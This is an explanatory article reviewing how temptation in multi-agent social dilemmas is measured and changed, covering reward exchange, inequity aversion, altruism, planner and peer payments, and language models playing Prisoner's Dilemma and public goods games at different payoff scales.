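| 0.29 | 540 | best | 4,173 | 0.06 |
| 0.25 | 510 | 0.17 | 4,613 | best |
| 0.22 | 524 | 0.27 | 4,289 | 0.20 |
| 0.18 | | | 4,313 | 0.17 |

The estimated self-interest level is between 0.29 and 0.33 for Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 for Clean Up. Agents in either game have to give away roughly 70% of what they earn.

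### Commons Harvest and Clean Up

In the first stage of training, groups of two to four agents in Commons Harvest preserved the apples in all five runs. Groups of five to seven quickly ate all the apples, so none could regrow and the total harvest collapsed.

Willis and colleagues explain this with the same reasoning as the earlier calculation for Harvest, in which taking an apple benefits an agent if the number of players exceeds the future loss c. A collapse that begins at five players would put c between 4 and 5. Leaving an apple is like contributing to a public good with k = c, so for seven players s* should be c/7, or between 0.57 and 0.71. The estimate is only about half that. One likely reason is that the calculation assumes an apple left on the tree stays there. If the other agents are already stripping the map, one of them will take it, so a lone agent that starts to hold back achieves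 very little.

A further experiment fits this explanation. Agents that had only ever played alone went straight into the full game. Without reward exchange, they did not learn to cooperate. They did when s was slightly above the estimated range, though more slowly than at s*. So groups with no history of selfish play can apparently learn to cooperate while keeping slightly more than s*. Agents already stuck in a selfish equilibrium have to share more to get out of it, and s* measures how much.

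In a recording of Clean Up from before reward exchange, three players clean at the start of an episode, leave as soon as apples appear, and return only when the apples have stopped growing. After training with reward exchange, one of the three cleaned full time and ate no apples. At s = 0.25, this cleaner would receive an eighth of what each of the six other players earned. If each of them earned 8, the cleaner would end up with 6 and the others with 7 each, so the cleaner would not be much worse off than the others.

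### Why Externality Mushrooms is not a dilemma

Externality Mushrooms looks like a dilemma, judging by its rules. A red mushroom gives a reward of 1 to whoever eats it. A green one gives 2, shared among all five players, so the eater gets 0.4. A blue one gives 3 to the other players and nothing to the eater. An orange one destroys red mushrooms. We would expect selfish agents to eat red mushrooms and to need reward exchange before they ate any other kind.

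Reward exchange didn't help, and the total reward fell slightly as s went down. When Willis and colleagues varied the number of cooperating and defecting policies, the total was highest with one defector, which violates their condition that cooperation always raises it. More surprisingly, each agent was generally better off cooperating.

Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so a player who eats a green one also benefits later, when others eat the new green mushrooms. That makes green the better choice even for a selfish player. Agents that trained in the five-player game from the start never discovered this because the benefit comes many steps later, so they ate red mushrooms almost exclusively. Agents that had started alone discovered it more easily, because with one player a green mushroom is worth 2 and a red one 1.

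The "defectors" in this game were therefore agents that had failed to learn what was in their own interest. A researcher who saw only the low rewards of agents trained from scratch could easily have called the game a severe social dilemma.

### How reliable are the estimates?

Five runs are few for estimating s*, because a value of s passes if its total is not *significantly* worse than the best, which is easier when results are noisy. More runs could reveal small shortfalls and lower the estimate. The estimate also depends on the significance threshold. In Clean Up, s = 0.29 failed with p = 0.06. At the more usual threshold of 0.05, it would have passed, and Clean Up would have had the same range as Commons Harvest. The data therefore don't show that one game is a harder dilemma than the other.

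The grid of values is also coarse. The researchers tested only two values of s between 0.77 and 0.33, so a dilemma with a mild temptation would get a very wide range.

The estimates also depend on the learning algorithm, since the benchmark is the best total that PPO reached. In Commons Harvest, the best total for seven agents was lower than what a single agent collected alone. All seven would have been better off if one had harvested and shared the reward while the other six stayed out of the way. A team reward can also be hard to learn from, because it obscures which rewards an agent helped to produce. In the experiment with agents that had only played alone, s* gave higher totals than a team reward in both games. Some of the improvement attributed to better incentives might therefore come from easier learning.

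SocialJax provides a rough comparison. Guo and colleagues trained PPO agents with different amounts of reward exchange in all nine of their games, then picked the smallest amount that achieved at least 95% of the best return. The table converts their exchange ratios into s.

| Game | Players | Return without exchange | Largest s that passed | Return at that s | Return with team reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
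| Coin Game | 2 | 39 | 0.67 | 162 | 164 |
| Coop Mining | 6 | 446 | 0.44 | 727 | 726 |
| Mushrooms | 5 | 232 | 0.33 | 415 | 398 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma Arena | 5 | 144 | 0.33 | 260 | 227 |
| Cleanup | 7 | 0 | 0.25 | 1,780 | 970 |
| Gift Refinement | 5 | 105 | 0.20 | 505 | 505 |
| Harvest, two maps with rooms | 7 | 71 and 69 | 0.18 | 323 and 328 | 338 and 342 |
| Harvest, open map | 7 | 67 | 0.14 | 420 | 420 |

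The Coin Game result agrees with theory. The game's idealised payoffs are those of the cap game on a different scale, so s* should be 0.75. Agents cooperated fully at 0.67 but not at 0.8, the next value up. The Cleanup result matches the 2025 estimate, but the Harvest result does not. On Harvest's open map, only a full team reward reached the 95% mark, although s = 0.18 missed it by 6 points out of 420. The maps, episode lengths and criteria differ between the two papers, so we can't tell which difference explains the Harvest mismatch.

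Reward exchange did improve results in the SocialJax version of Mushrooms. The regrowth rules are different in that version, so it may be a real dilemma. But Guo and colleagues did not start with one player and add others, and their selfish agents may have missed the long-term value of green mushrooms. Guo and colleagues describe their ratios as related to the self-interest level and leave a formal estimate to future work.

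Reward exchange also requires binding agreements and a currency that all the players value equally, which many situations lack. Bill, for example, can't hand over a quarter of his pleasure in a blue cap. Willis and colleagues point out that players won't always want to sign, either. In Chicken, a player who is sure the other driver will swerve expects 4 from defecting but would get only 3 under the contract. The designer of a simulation can impose the exchange, so these objections matter more when reward exchange is used as a solution than when s* is used as a measure.

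The most useful experiment for a study of temptation would be to change one rule of a game and measure how s* changes. Willis and colleagues suggest varying how scarce the resources are, but no later study seems to have measured this. The invented returns for Gathering in the section on trained policies suggest what to expect. When apples are plentiful, greed is −30, fear is 8 and T − S is 43, so s* is 0.81. When apples are scarce, greed rises to 20 and s* falls to 0.53. This is close to the minimum of 0.5 because an attacker then gains almost as much as its victim loses.

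## Preferences and payments that change an agent's temptation

Reward exchange changes the reward each player receives without changing the rules of the game. A designer can get a similar effect by making agents care about each other's rewards or by paying them to cooperate. Greed in the game is still T − R, but a learning agent responds to effective greed, which is the same difference calculated after the preference or payment is included in the reward. Effective fear is defined the same way.

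### Aversion to being ahead and to being behind

The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed the best-known preference of this kind, inequity aversion, in 1999. If N players earn r₁ to r_N, player i's utility is

Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

where both sums run over the other players. The weight α applies when a player earns less than others, and β when it earns more. Hughes and colleagues compare the two aversions to envy and guilt.

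With two players, only the unequal outcomes change. T becomes T − β(T − S) and S becomes S − α(T − S), so

effective greed = T − R − β(T − S)

effective fear = P − S + α(T − S).

In the cap game these are 1 − 4β and 1 + 4α. Greed vanishes at β = 1/4, the same share that players had to give away under reward exchange. The two values match because a player who is ahead weights its own reward by 1 − β and its partner's by β. A player who is behind puts a negative weight on its partner's reward, so it benefits from the partner's losses.

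| α | β | Effective greed | Effective fear | Game the players act on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 0 | 0.5 | −1 | 1 | Stag Hunt |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 3 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 | 3 | Stag Hunt |

Enough guilt turns the cap game into a Stag Hunt, in which mutual defection is still an equilibrium. With guilt β = 0.5 and no envy, a player should cooperate if it thinks its partner will cooperate more than half the time. Judging by the payoff table, envy only makes cooperation harder. Adding envy of α = 0.5, for example, raises the threshold to three quarters.

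That changes if players can punish each other. Suppose an exploited player in the cap game can pay 1 to fine the other player 50. A selfish player gains nothing from this in a single encounter. An envious player is 4 behind, which lowers its utility by 4α, and the fine would remove that loss. Ignoring guilt, fining is worthwhile if α is above 1/4. Would-be defectors then have a reason not to defect, even if they have no social preferences. If they are fined with probability q, their greed falls to 1 − 50q, so a 2% chance is enough to cancel it.

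### Guilt in Cleanup and policing in Harvest

Hughes and colleagues tested both aversions in 2018 on Cleanup and Harvest, where a player can pay 1 to fine another 50. The formula needed adapting, because players in a Markov game earn their rewards at different moments. Each agent therefore saw a running record of every player's rewards,

eₜ = γλeₜ₋₁ + rₜ

where λ sets how fast old rewards fade, and the formula compared these records at every step.

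This makes the weights hard to compare with those for a payoff table. If the record fades by 5% per step, one apple adds 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² and so on, which comes to 20. An agent that stays ahead of everybody can then pay up to 20β for a single apple, so even β = 0.05 could cancel the apple's value. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. (Their appendix swaps the two letters.)

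The agents trained in groups of five with A3C, in which many copies of each agent play in parallel and update its policy. Agents without social preferences did badly in both games. In Cleanup, when all five agents were averse to being ahead, two of them regularly cleaned large amounts of waste and the group's return was high.

Guilt only worked if it was widespread. The paper's short-term model suggests why. If a defector earns d and a cooperator earns c, guilt lowers the defector's reward by its guilt weight times (d − c) times the share of the group that cooperates. An agent surrounded by free-riders is ahead of few others, so it feels little guilt. Envy didn't help in Cleanup. A fine may stop a free-rider's current behavior, but it doesn't make cleaning more attractive.

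In Harvest the results were reversed. Guilt in all five agents helped slightly, while a single envious agent was enough to make the harvest sustainable, because it fined agents that took too much. Each fine lowered the group's total reward by 51, and the group lost a large part of its harvest this way.

Delaying the social part of the reward removed the benefit in both games. A delay barely changes what a policy earns over a whole episode, so effective greed in an empirical payoff matrix would be about the same with or without it. The preferences must therefore help partly by penalising an agent soon after it defects, whereas the natural penalty, an empty orchard, comes much later.

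Three smaller games showed how the preferences affect behavior when there is no dilemma. Two players sat in separate rooms, and one had a button. Selfish agents had no reason to press it and didn't. Guilty agents pressed it to give away their own apples. Envious agents pressed a button that destroyed a richer player's apples, although they gained nothing.

*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* retested inequity aversion in Harvest and found much worse results. Seven agents trained with PPO over eight runs and ended with an average group return of −1,935 per episode. Each hit lowers the group return by 51, so a return that low requires at least 38 hits. Agents almost stopped harvesting or fired at one another. In the 2018 experiments, one envious agent could police four others, but here all seven agents had the preference, so each had a reason to fire at whoever was ahead. That may explain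 the difference, though the algorithm, map and group size also changed.

Strong guilt backfired in Cleanup too. An agent that has just eaten appears much better off than one that is cleaning, even if apples are about to grow for the cleaner, so some groups stopped eating altogether. Agents did better in another version, where they estimated the others' rewards from their own experience and also counted what the others could expect to earn next. Each of the five agents then did about a fifth of the cleaning and ate about a fifth of the apples. But when agents could see only part of the map, counting expected rewards made them misjudge who was better off, and cooperation collapsed.

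### Altruism, and who does the work

An altruistic agent adds a fraction a of the other player's reward to its own. In the cap game, effective greed and effective fear both equal 1 − 3a, so both are zero at a = 1/3. Guilt can't eliminate both because it has no effect on a player who is behind.

Altruistic agents may still divide the work unequally, however. In the same Cleanup experiments, altruistic agents that could see the others' true rewards collected the most apples, 1,530 per episode, but the two poorest agents did 96% of the cleaning, and the poorest earned nothing. The guilty agents that shared the work equally collected about 12% fewer apples.

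*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* combines the two motives in one formula:

u = (a × own^ρ + (1 − a) × other^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here a is the weight on the agent's own reward. At ρ = 1 this is a plain weighted average, and lower values of ρ penalise inequality more. The paper wrongly gives ρ = 0 as the neutral value. In Cleanup the researchers used a = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2. With those values, the cap game's T falls from 4 to about 0.01, because the partner has nothing, and S rises from 0 to 0.67. Effective greed is about −3 and effective fear is 0.33. A plain weighted average would give −1.8 for both, so altruism alone would have removed the dilemma in this game, and the inequality penalty brings back a little fear.

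Consistent with these separate roles, stronger altruism made agents clean more in the experiments, while stronger fairness spread the cleaning more evenly without increasing it. In a hard version of Cleanup, where half of all attempts to clean failed, two agents with both preferences each did a substantial amount of cleaning in nine runs out of ten. Inequity-averse pairs shared the cleaning this way in two runs. Pairs that maximised their average reward never did, because one agent always cleaned for both, and they earned 42% less. The gap was smaller in the standard version, where pairs with both preferences shared the cleaning in six runs and inequity-averse pairs in three. The paper's Harvest comparison also favours the combined preference, but it uses a single random seed. The paper has the layout of a 2022 conference, so the experiments are probably older than its 2026 release date suggests.

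*Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* gets fairness by taking logarithms. Each agent maximises the log of its own payoff plus α times the logs of the others', where α now measures altruism. Mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium at

α = log(T/R)/log(R/S).

This measure requires positive payoffs, so it doesn't work for the cap game, where S is 0. Adding 1 to every payoff gives a threshold of 0.16, and adding 5 gives 0.25. As the constant grows, the threshold approaches 1/3, the value for ordinary altruism. The measure therefore depends on where the payoff scale starts, and gridworld designers don't usually choose that starting point with this effect in mind.

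In Cleanup with seven agents, fully altruistic agents that maximised the sum of logs produced about 120 apples per episode, compared with about 40 for agents that maximised the plain sum. Only two of the seven plain-sum agents learned to harvest. Of the altruism levels tested, an α of 0.7 did best and full altruism did worst, possibly because shared rewards are harder to learn from. Episodes lasted 100 steps and training lasted only 300,000 steps, so the plain-sum agents might have caught up with more time.

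### When the temptations are unequal

All of these formulas treat a difference in reward as a sign that one player has taken advantage of another. That makes sense if the players are alike. *Fairness over Equality* tests what happens when they are not, using a Coin Game where one player gets 0.5 per coin and a penalty of 1 for losing one, while the other gets 1.5 and a penalty of 3.

With the assumptions from the earlier Coin Game calculation, the payoffs per coin are:

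| Player | R | S | T | P | Greed | Normalised greed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low reward | 0.25 | −0.125 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| High reward | 0.75 | −0.375 | 1.125 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.5 |

Raw greed differs by a factor of three, but normalised greed is the same, so both players face the same dilemma in different units.

Inequity aversion upsets this. If both cooperate, the low-reward player is 0.5 behind through nobody's fault. If it defects, it is 0.75 ahead. Its effective greed is therefore

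0.125 + 0.5α − 0.75β.

Between equal players, envy affected only fear, but here it also raises greed. With α = 5 and β = 0.05, the low-reward player's greed rises about twentyfold, from 0.125 to 2.59, so a preference that was supposed to bring cooperation gives this player a strong reason to defect.

The paper's Harvest experiment, with five low-reward and five high-reward agents, shows two ways equalising rewards can go wrong. Inequity-averse low-reward agents fell so far behind that they stopped moving and left the apples to the others. Under another preference, for a target ratio between an agent's own reward and everyone else's, low-reward agents fired specifically at high-reward ones. In the Coin Game, inequity aversion produced some cooperation, but the high-reward player had more trouble learning to cooperate, which the calculation above doesn't predict.

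The proposed correction scales each agent's reward to the range between the lowest and highest rewards that agent has received, then compares agents. In the Coin Game, mutual cooperation is three quarters of the way from S to T for both players, so neither counts as behind the other. The paper also gives agents with more influence a larger social weight, and lets agents share what they know about players who are out of sight. With all three changes, both types of agent cooperated more, and the targeted attacks in Harvest stopped. I would be cautious about the range, though.

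 An agent that has only ever done badly has a narrow range, and a mediocre result can look like a good one within it.

Normalising also does not remove the inequality. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, two of five Cleanup agents valued an apple at 2 instead of 1. Those two ate about as many apples as the others under every method, so their return was about twice as high. Whether that is fair depends on what the designer wants to equalise.

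### Preferences that can change after training

In the original Wolfpack, Leibo and colleagues fixed the rewards for lone and team captures before training. In *Tunable Behaviours in Sequential Social Dilemmas using Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, O'Callaghan and Mannion (2021) kept the two rewards separate and gave each wolf a weight for each. They drew new weights for each wolf at the start of every training episode and fed them into its network along with the view of the map. After training, they could make a wolf more or less cooperative by changing these weights, without retraining it.

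The weights directly change an agent's temptation. In the earlier Wolfpack example, waiting for a partner was worthwhile if a team capture gave more than 1.5 times the reward of a lone capture. If the two weights add up to 1 and the captures otherwise give equal rewards, waiting is worthwhile when the weight on team captures is above 0.6.

The researchers ran 250 episodes for each pairing of cooperativeness levels on a 16×16 map. Team captures became more common even when only one of the two wolves became more cooperative. The wolves also behaved sensibly at weights they had not trained with. With a third wolf, captures by two and by three wolves both rose with cooperativeness, though captures by three were rarer.

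This design varies only the weights and keeps the map and the trained network the same. It therefore avoids a problem with the 2017 experiments, where changing the map could also change how hard each behaviour was to learn. It would be a good way to measure how behaviour responds to temptation, although the network may still have learned one kind of hunting better than the other.

### A planner that pays agents to cooperate

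Payments from outside the agent can also change its temptation. In *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018) added a planner that observes two learners and can raise or lower each one's reward by up to 3 per round. The planner predicts how a payment will change the learners' next update and chooses payments that should raise their total reward. It also incurs a small cost for making payments.

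Each learner had a single parameter, its probability of cooperating, which started at 25%. R was 3 and P was 1 in all three games. The table gives the probability of mutual cooperation after 4,000 rounds, averaged over ten runs. For the third row of results, the planner then stopped and the learners played another 4,000 rounds.

| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greed and fear | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and −1 | −1 and 1 |
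| No planner | 0.004% | 3.7% | 0.004% |
| With planner | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| After the planner stops | 0.48% | 53.8% | 99.6% |
| Planner can only redistribute | 91.4% | 98.9% | 69.2% |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the planner's payments soon pushed effective greed and fear below zero. The planner first rewarded cooperation, which cost little while cooperation was rare. Once the learners mostly cooperated, it switched to punishing defection, which cost little because defection was now rare. The amount it actually paid out fell towards zero, but it had to keep the threat of punishment in place.

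How much cooperation remains after the planner stops depends on greed. The Stag Hunt has no greed, and cooperation sustains itself once each player cooperates more than half the time. The learners started below that level, so they needed the planner only to get them past it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the underlying game still had a greed of 1, and cooperation almost disappeared. In Chicken, cooperation ended between these two levels, varied widely between runs, and might have fallen further with more time.

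A planner that can only move rewards from one player to the other is less effective against fear. The Stag Hunt result of 69.2% has a standard deviation of 45.3 points, which is what we would expect if about seven of the ten runs succeeded and the others failed completely. The main results assume the planner knows the learners' exact expected payoffs. When it had to estimate them, mutual cooperation fell to 61% in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 52% in Chicken, but stayed at 96% in the Stag Hunt.

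### Payments between peers when rewards change

Agents can also pay one another, but a fixed payment may stop working if the game's rewards change during training. In the MATE method, agents acknowledge each other's cooperation with tokens worth x. Altmann and colleagues give the resulting payoffs as R + 2x, S + x, T − x and P. In the cap game, x = 1 is enough to remove greed and fear. If all the game's payoffs then grow tenfold and x stays at 1, effective greed is 7 and effective fear is 9.

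Their own method, DRIVE, ties the payment to the rewards:

1. An agent that has done at least as well as it expected tells its neighbours what it earned.
2. Each neighbour subtracts that amount from its own recent average and sends back the difference.
3. Both agents adjust their rewards by the difference.

If one player keeps exploiting the other, the difference approaches S − T, and the players swap payoffs. In the cap game, the exploiter gets 0 and its victim gets 4. Effective greed and fear are both −3. Multiplying the payoffs by ten makes them −30, so cooperation is still dominant.

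The experiments covered a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the Coin Game with two and four players, and Harvest with twelve. Each method ran 20 times, for 4,000 training rounds each time. Rewards grew steadily to five times their original size, shrank to about 2% of it, rose in steps, or swung up and down. DRIVE kept agents cooperating throughout, apart from brief dips when the swinging rewards came close to zero. MATE lost much of its cooperation in almost every case.

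All of these changes multiplied every reward by the same number or added the same constant, so normalised greed and fear never changed, except where the rewards became zero. The study tests whether a method can cope with a change of units. It does not test how agents respond if temptation itself grows while they learn. DRIVE's swap should still work if only T rises, since it needs only T > R > P > S.

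Inequity aversion also failed in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but changing rewards can't be the main reason. Both of its terms grow in proportion to the payoffs, so the β at which greed disappears stays the same. That β is 1/3 with the paper's payoffs of 0, −1, −2 and −3 for T, R, P and S. The researchers used β = 0.05, which had worked in the 2018 gridworlds. In the paper's payoff table, this lowers greed only from 1 to 0.85, while α = 5 raises fear from 1 to 16.

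### Are these agents exploitable, and is there still a dilemma?

Hughes and colleagues concede that their guilty agents are easy to exploit. The payoff calculations suggest that altruism can carry more of this risk than guilt. Guilt leaves fear in the cap game at 1, so a guilty player that recognises a defector will still defect against it. An altruist whose parameter a is above 1/3 has negative effective fear and keeps cooperating with a defector, for a payoff of 0 every round. Payments between peers depend on honest reporting. A DRIVE agent that sends false differences can impose penalties on cooperators, and if nobody follows the protocol, the original dilemma returns.

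*Exploring the Impact of Tunable Agents in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2021) argues that a fixed policy is at a disadvantage if opponents change their strategies after training, and that a tunable agent, which has adjustable weights, can become more selfish when that happens. But the researchers set the weights in these experiments. To protect itself, an agent would also need a rule for when to change them, like the one the retaliating partner in the Coin Game had.

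Another objection is that the designer has removed the dilemma, which is largely true. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that their modified game is no longer a social dilemma, and agents can be expected to cooperate once cooperation yields a higher payoff. Hughes and colleagues rejected a shared team reward as a baseline partly because it assumes away the question of how individuals become altruistic. But inequity aversion strong enough to make greed negative also assumes away much of that question.

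These preferences and payments leave the game's own payoffs unchanged, so the original temptation matters again as soon as the payments stop or a selfish agent joins. In the cap game, greed disappears at a guilt weight of 1/4 or an altruism weight of 1/3, and both weights would be larger if T were higher. An experiment can therefore still show how strong the temptation was if it reports these weights and scores the agents on their original rewards.

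## Payoff changes and language-model agents

The learners in the earlier sections learn the payoff for defection by trying it, but a language model gets the payoffs from its prompt. Raising T from 4 to 5 changes one character of that text. The models in the experiments below have fixed weights, so they don't learn from reward during play. They can adapt to a partner only because each new prompt lists what happened in earlier rounds.

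A language model could therefore change its choice for reasons unrelated to temptation. It might work out which action has the higher payoff, but it might also react to the size of the numbers or the words around them, or recognise the game. The payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 appear in many textbooks because Robert Axelrod used them in his computer tournaments around 1980, and a model trained on those textbooks may repeat the advice in them without calculating anything.

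Comparing two kinds of payoff change can help separate these possibilities. Multiplying every payoff by the same number leaves normalised greed and fear unchanged, so a change in behaviour isn't a response to temptation. Raising T alone, or making each player's cooperation worth more to the other, changes the strength of the dilemma.

### Rewards or penalties?

Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, had pairs of language models play a repeated game with these numbers, which the team also used in a follow-up, *More at Stake* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026):

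| | Other player picks A | Other player picks B |
|---|---|---|
| Pick A | 6 | 0 |
| Pick B | 10 | 2 |

If the numbers are penalties, A is better whatever the other player does, but both players do better when both choose B than when both choose A, so A is defection. Written as negative payoffs, R is −2, S is −10, T is 0 and P is −6, so greed is 2, fear is 4 and the value of cooperation is 4. Normalised greed is 0.5 and normalised fear is 1.

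If the numbers are rewards, the roles of the actions switch, so B is the dominant action and A is cooperation. Normalised greed is then 1 and normalised fear is 0.5. A reader who picks the wrong interpretation would count every defection as cooperation and confuse greed with fear.

The 2025 paper mixes the reward and penalty conventions. It orders the payoffs as rewards, with T = 10 and S = 0, but labels A as defection and reports the results as penalties that the agents should minimise. Only the penalty reading fits those labels, and the follow-up states it explicitly. The 2025 paper also swaps the two unequal outcomes in its example for the smallest payoffs, which would leave no dilemma under either reading. This is probably a misprint, since the follow-up has them in the correct order.

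The Arabic and Chinese prompts in the follow-up are also inconsistent, because they list penalties but tell the player to maximise a reward. A model that takes this literally should pick B, which the researchers count as cooperation, so we can't compare the level of cooperation in these languages with the level in English. Comparisons between payoff scales within one language are safer, because the wording was the same at every scale.

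### Multiplying every payoff

In the 2025 experiment, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large, all models from 2024, played ten rounds in English or Vietnamese, with penalties multiplied by 0.1, 1 or 10. The first version of the follow-up, from January 2026, used the same models and multipliers, added French, Arabic and Chinese, and covered 1,800 games. In both experiments, each agent's prompt described it as cooperative or selfish.

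Both papers report more defection at the smallest scale, but they show this in charts of total penalties and don't tabulate cooperation rates. In the 2025 experiment, GPT-4o became more selfish as the payoffs shrank, while Mistral Large tended to do the opposite and Claude 3.5 Haiku showed no consistent pattern. With Vietnamese prompts at the smallest scale, Haiku seemed to maximise its penalties, which looks more like a misreading than a strategy.

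The January version sorted each agent's ten moves into four standard strategies. GPT-4o's share of constant defection fell by about 15 percentage points from the smallest scale to the largest. Across all models the effect was small, with a Cramér's V (a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1) of 0.065. One supporting test reports p < 0.001, but its F-statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.02.

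From these results, the January version concludes that models like GPT-4o are essentially rational agents that respond well to changes in penalties. But a rational player would ignore the scale, so a model that responds to it departs from rational play in that respect. The prompts also gave the number of rounds, so players who reason back from the last round should defect throughout, at every scale.

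The team later expanded the study with data it assembled in August and September 2026. Six newer models played 12,000 ten-round games at ten scales, from 0.01 to 1,000. Raw greed ranged from 0.02 to 2,000, while normalised greed stayed at 0.5. The table shows the percentage of cooperative choices at seven of the scales. The last column shows the gap, in percentage points, between the highest and lowest rates across all ten scales.

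| Model | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41 | 38 | 37 | 45 | 44 | 41 | 40 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44 | 54 | 64 | 58 | 63 | 66 | 65 | 24 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 79 | 69 | 87 | 77 | 75 | 73 | 68 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 64 | 65 | 62 | 64 | 60 | 58 | 58 | 7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 48 | 49 | 46 | 42 | 42 | 40 | 41 | 10 |
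| Grok 4.20 | 27 | 44 | 82 | 81 | 88 | 65 | 87 | 64 |

Every model responded to the scale by more than chance would explain, but not in the same direction. If raw greed is taken as the measure of temptation, these results imply that Grok 4.20 generally cooperates more when temptation is stronger and that Qwen3 cooperates slightly less. Averaging across models hides much of this, since the average over the five main models (all but Gemini 3.1) moved by only 15 points, while those models individually moved by 25 on average.

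The prompt's language also mattered. With English prompts, Grok's cooperation rate rose from 14% at the smallest scale to 100% at the largest, but with Chinese prompts its highest and lowest rates were only 38 percentage points apart.

### Why would the scale matter?

The payoff scale affected Grok's first move as strongly as its later ones. There is no history at the first move, so the cause must be in the prompt. Huynh and colleagues suggest several explanations, including that parts of the prompt don't scale. The story and the line about the agent's character stay the same while the numbers shrink, so the words may have more influence when the numbers are tiny. The MATE method from the previous section had a similar weakness, because its tokens kept a fixed value while the game's rewards grew.

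The effect of the character line depended on the scale. At the original scale, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 18 points more often as a "cooperative" agent than as a "selfish" one. When no penalty in the table exceeded 1, the effect reversed, and the "selfish" agents cooperated over 20 points more often. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite showed a similar reversal.

In Qwen3 and Grok, the character line had the opposite of its intended effect at every scale. Qwen3 cooperated 80% of the time as a selfish agent and 7% as a cooperative one. The researchers think this happened because, in the story about prisoners, "cooperative" could mean cooperating with the police. If so, the models' choices were sensible under that reading, but the researchers' labels don't match it.

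Another possible cause is the way models process unfamiliar decimals, since the biggest changes mostly came at or below the original scale. A small check on Gemini 3.5 is some evidence against the simplest version of this idea. Writing the same penalties with three decimal places instead of two changed cooperation by about one point, while raising the scale from 0.1 to 1 changed it by about ten. The study's results don't distinguish between the remaining explanations, which include differences in how the companies trained their models and a distorted imitation of how people respond to higher stakes.

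Evolutionary theory doesn't explain the pattern either, although both earlier papers had described their results as consistent with it. In the expanded version, the team calculated what would happen in a population of 100 players who tend to copy whoever earns more. Larger payoffs widen the gaps in earnings, so players copy the higher earner more reliably. The long-run share of constant defectors rises from 27% at the smallest scale to nearly 100% at a scale of 100. Among the language models, however, the share of play resembling constant defection fell from 44% at the smallest scale to 28% at the largest.

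### A public goods game that changes the temptation

The 2025 paper also includes an experiment in which the incentives do change. Three models played a public goods game in which each could contribute 10 to a pool. The pool grew by a factor of 1.1, 2.0 or 2.9, and the players split it equally. R is a player's payoff if all three contribute, S if only that player contributes, and T if only the other two do. If nobody contributes, everyone gets 0.

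| Factor | R | S | T | Greed and fear | Value of cooperation | Normalised greed and fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1 | −6.33 | 7.33 | 6.33 | 1 | 6.33 |
| 2.0 | 10 | −3.33 | 13.33 | 3.33 | 10 | 0.33 |
| 2.9 | 19 | −0.33 | 19.33 | 0.33 | 19 | 0.02 |

T rises with the factor, but R rises faster, so the temptation gets weaker. At a factor of 2.9, a player gains almost nothing by keeping the money.

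GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large all contributed more when the factor was higher, in both English and Vietnamese, for most of the ten rounds. We would expect this if the models respond to the strength of the dilemma. Almost all of the response must have come from agents instructed to be cooperative, because those instructed to be selfish contributed at most about 2% of the time.

The result doesn't show that greed was responsible, since greed, fear and the value of cooperation all changed together. The prompt makes greed an especially doubtful explanation. It gives worked examples of the player's payoff when everyone contributes (R), when only the player contributes (S) and when nobody does (P), but not of T, the payoff from free-riding on the other two. A model has to calculate T for itself, so the models could have responded to the printed values of R and S without considering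 T.

### Scaling and bonuses in the same game

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) includes both kinds of payoff change in one experiment. Language models played a single round of a Prisoner's Dilemma after reading that the other player's decision-making was similar to theirs by some percentage. The researchers either multiplied every payoff by 3 or 10, or gave each player a bonus of 3 or 7 points whenever the other cooperated.

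The bonus increases the value of cooperation without changing raw greed or fear. It raises R and T equally, and it doesn't affect P or S because neither involves a cooperating partner.

The paper's model of the decision treats similarity as the probability b that the other player will make the same switch. A player who considers moving from mutual defection to cooperation then expects bR + (1 − b)S, compared with P for staying put. Switching pays if

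b ≥ (P − S)/(R − S) = Dr′/(1 + Dr′).

If we start from mutual cooperation instead, the threshold is Dg′/(1 + Dg′), which is the same as the retaliation threshold for the discount factor because greed equals fear here.

| Version | R | S | T | P | Greed | Normalised greed | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Payoffs × 3 | 6 | 0 | 9 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 50% |
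| Payoffs × 10 | 20 | 0 | 30 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 50% |
| Bonus of 3 | 5 | 0 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 20% |
| Bonus of 7 | 9 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.125 | 11% |

Three of the five models behaved much as the normalised measure predicts. In the original game, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B started to cooperate fully between 60% and 80% similarity. Multiplying the payoffs made no qualitative difference. With the bonuses, they cooperated almost always once similarity reached 10% to 30%.

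The other two models are harder to fit. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level of similarity, whatever the payoffs. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated at lower similarity when there was a bonus, but its cooperation fell again when similarity was very high, which the formula can't explain.

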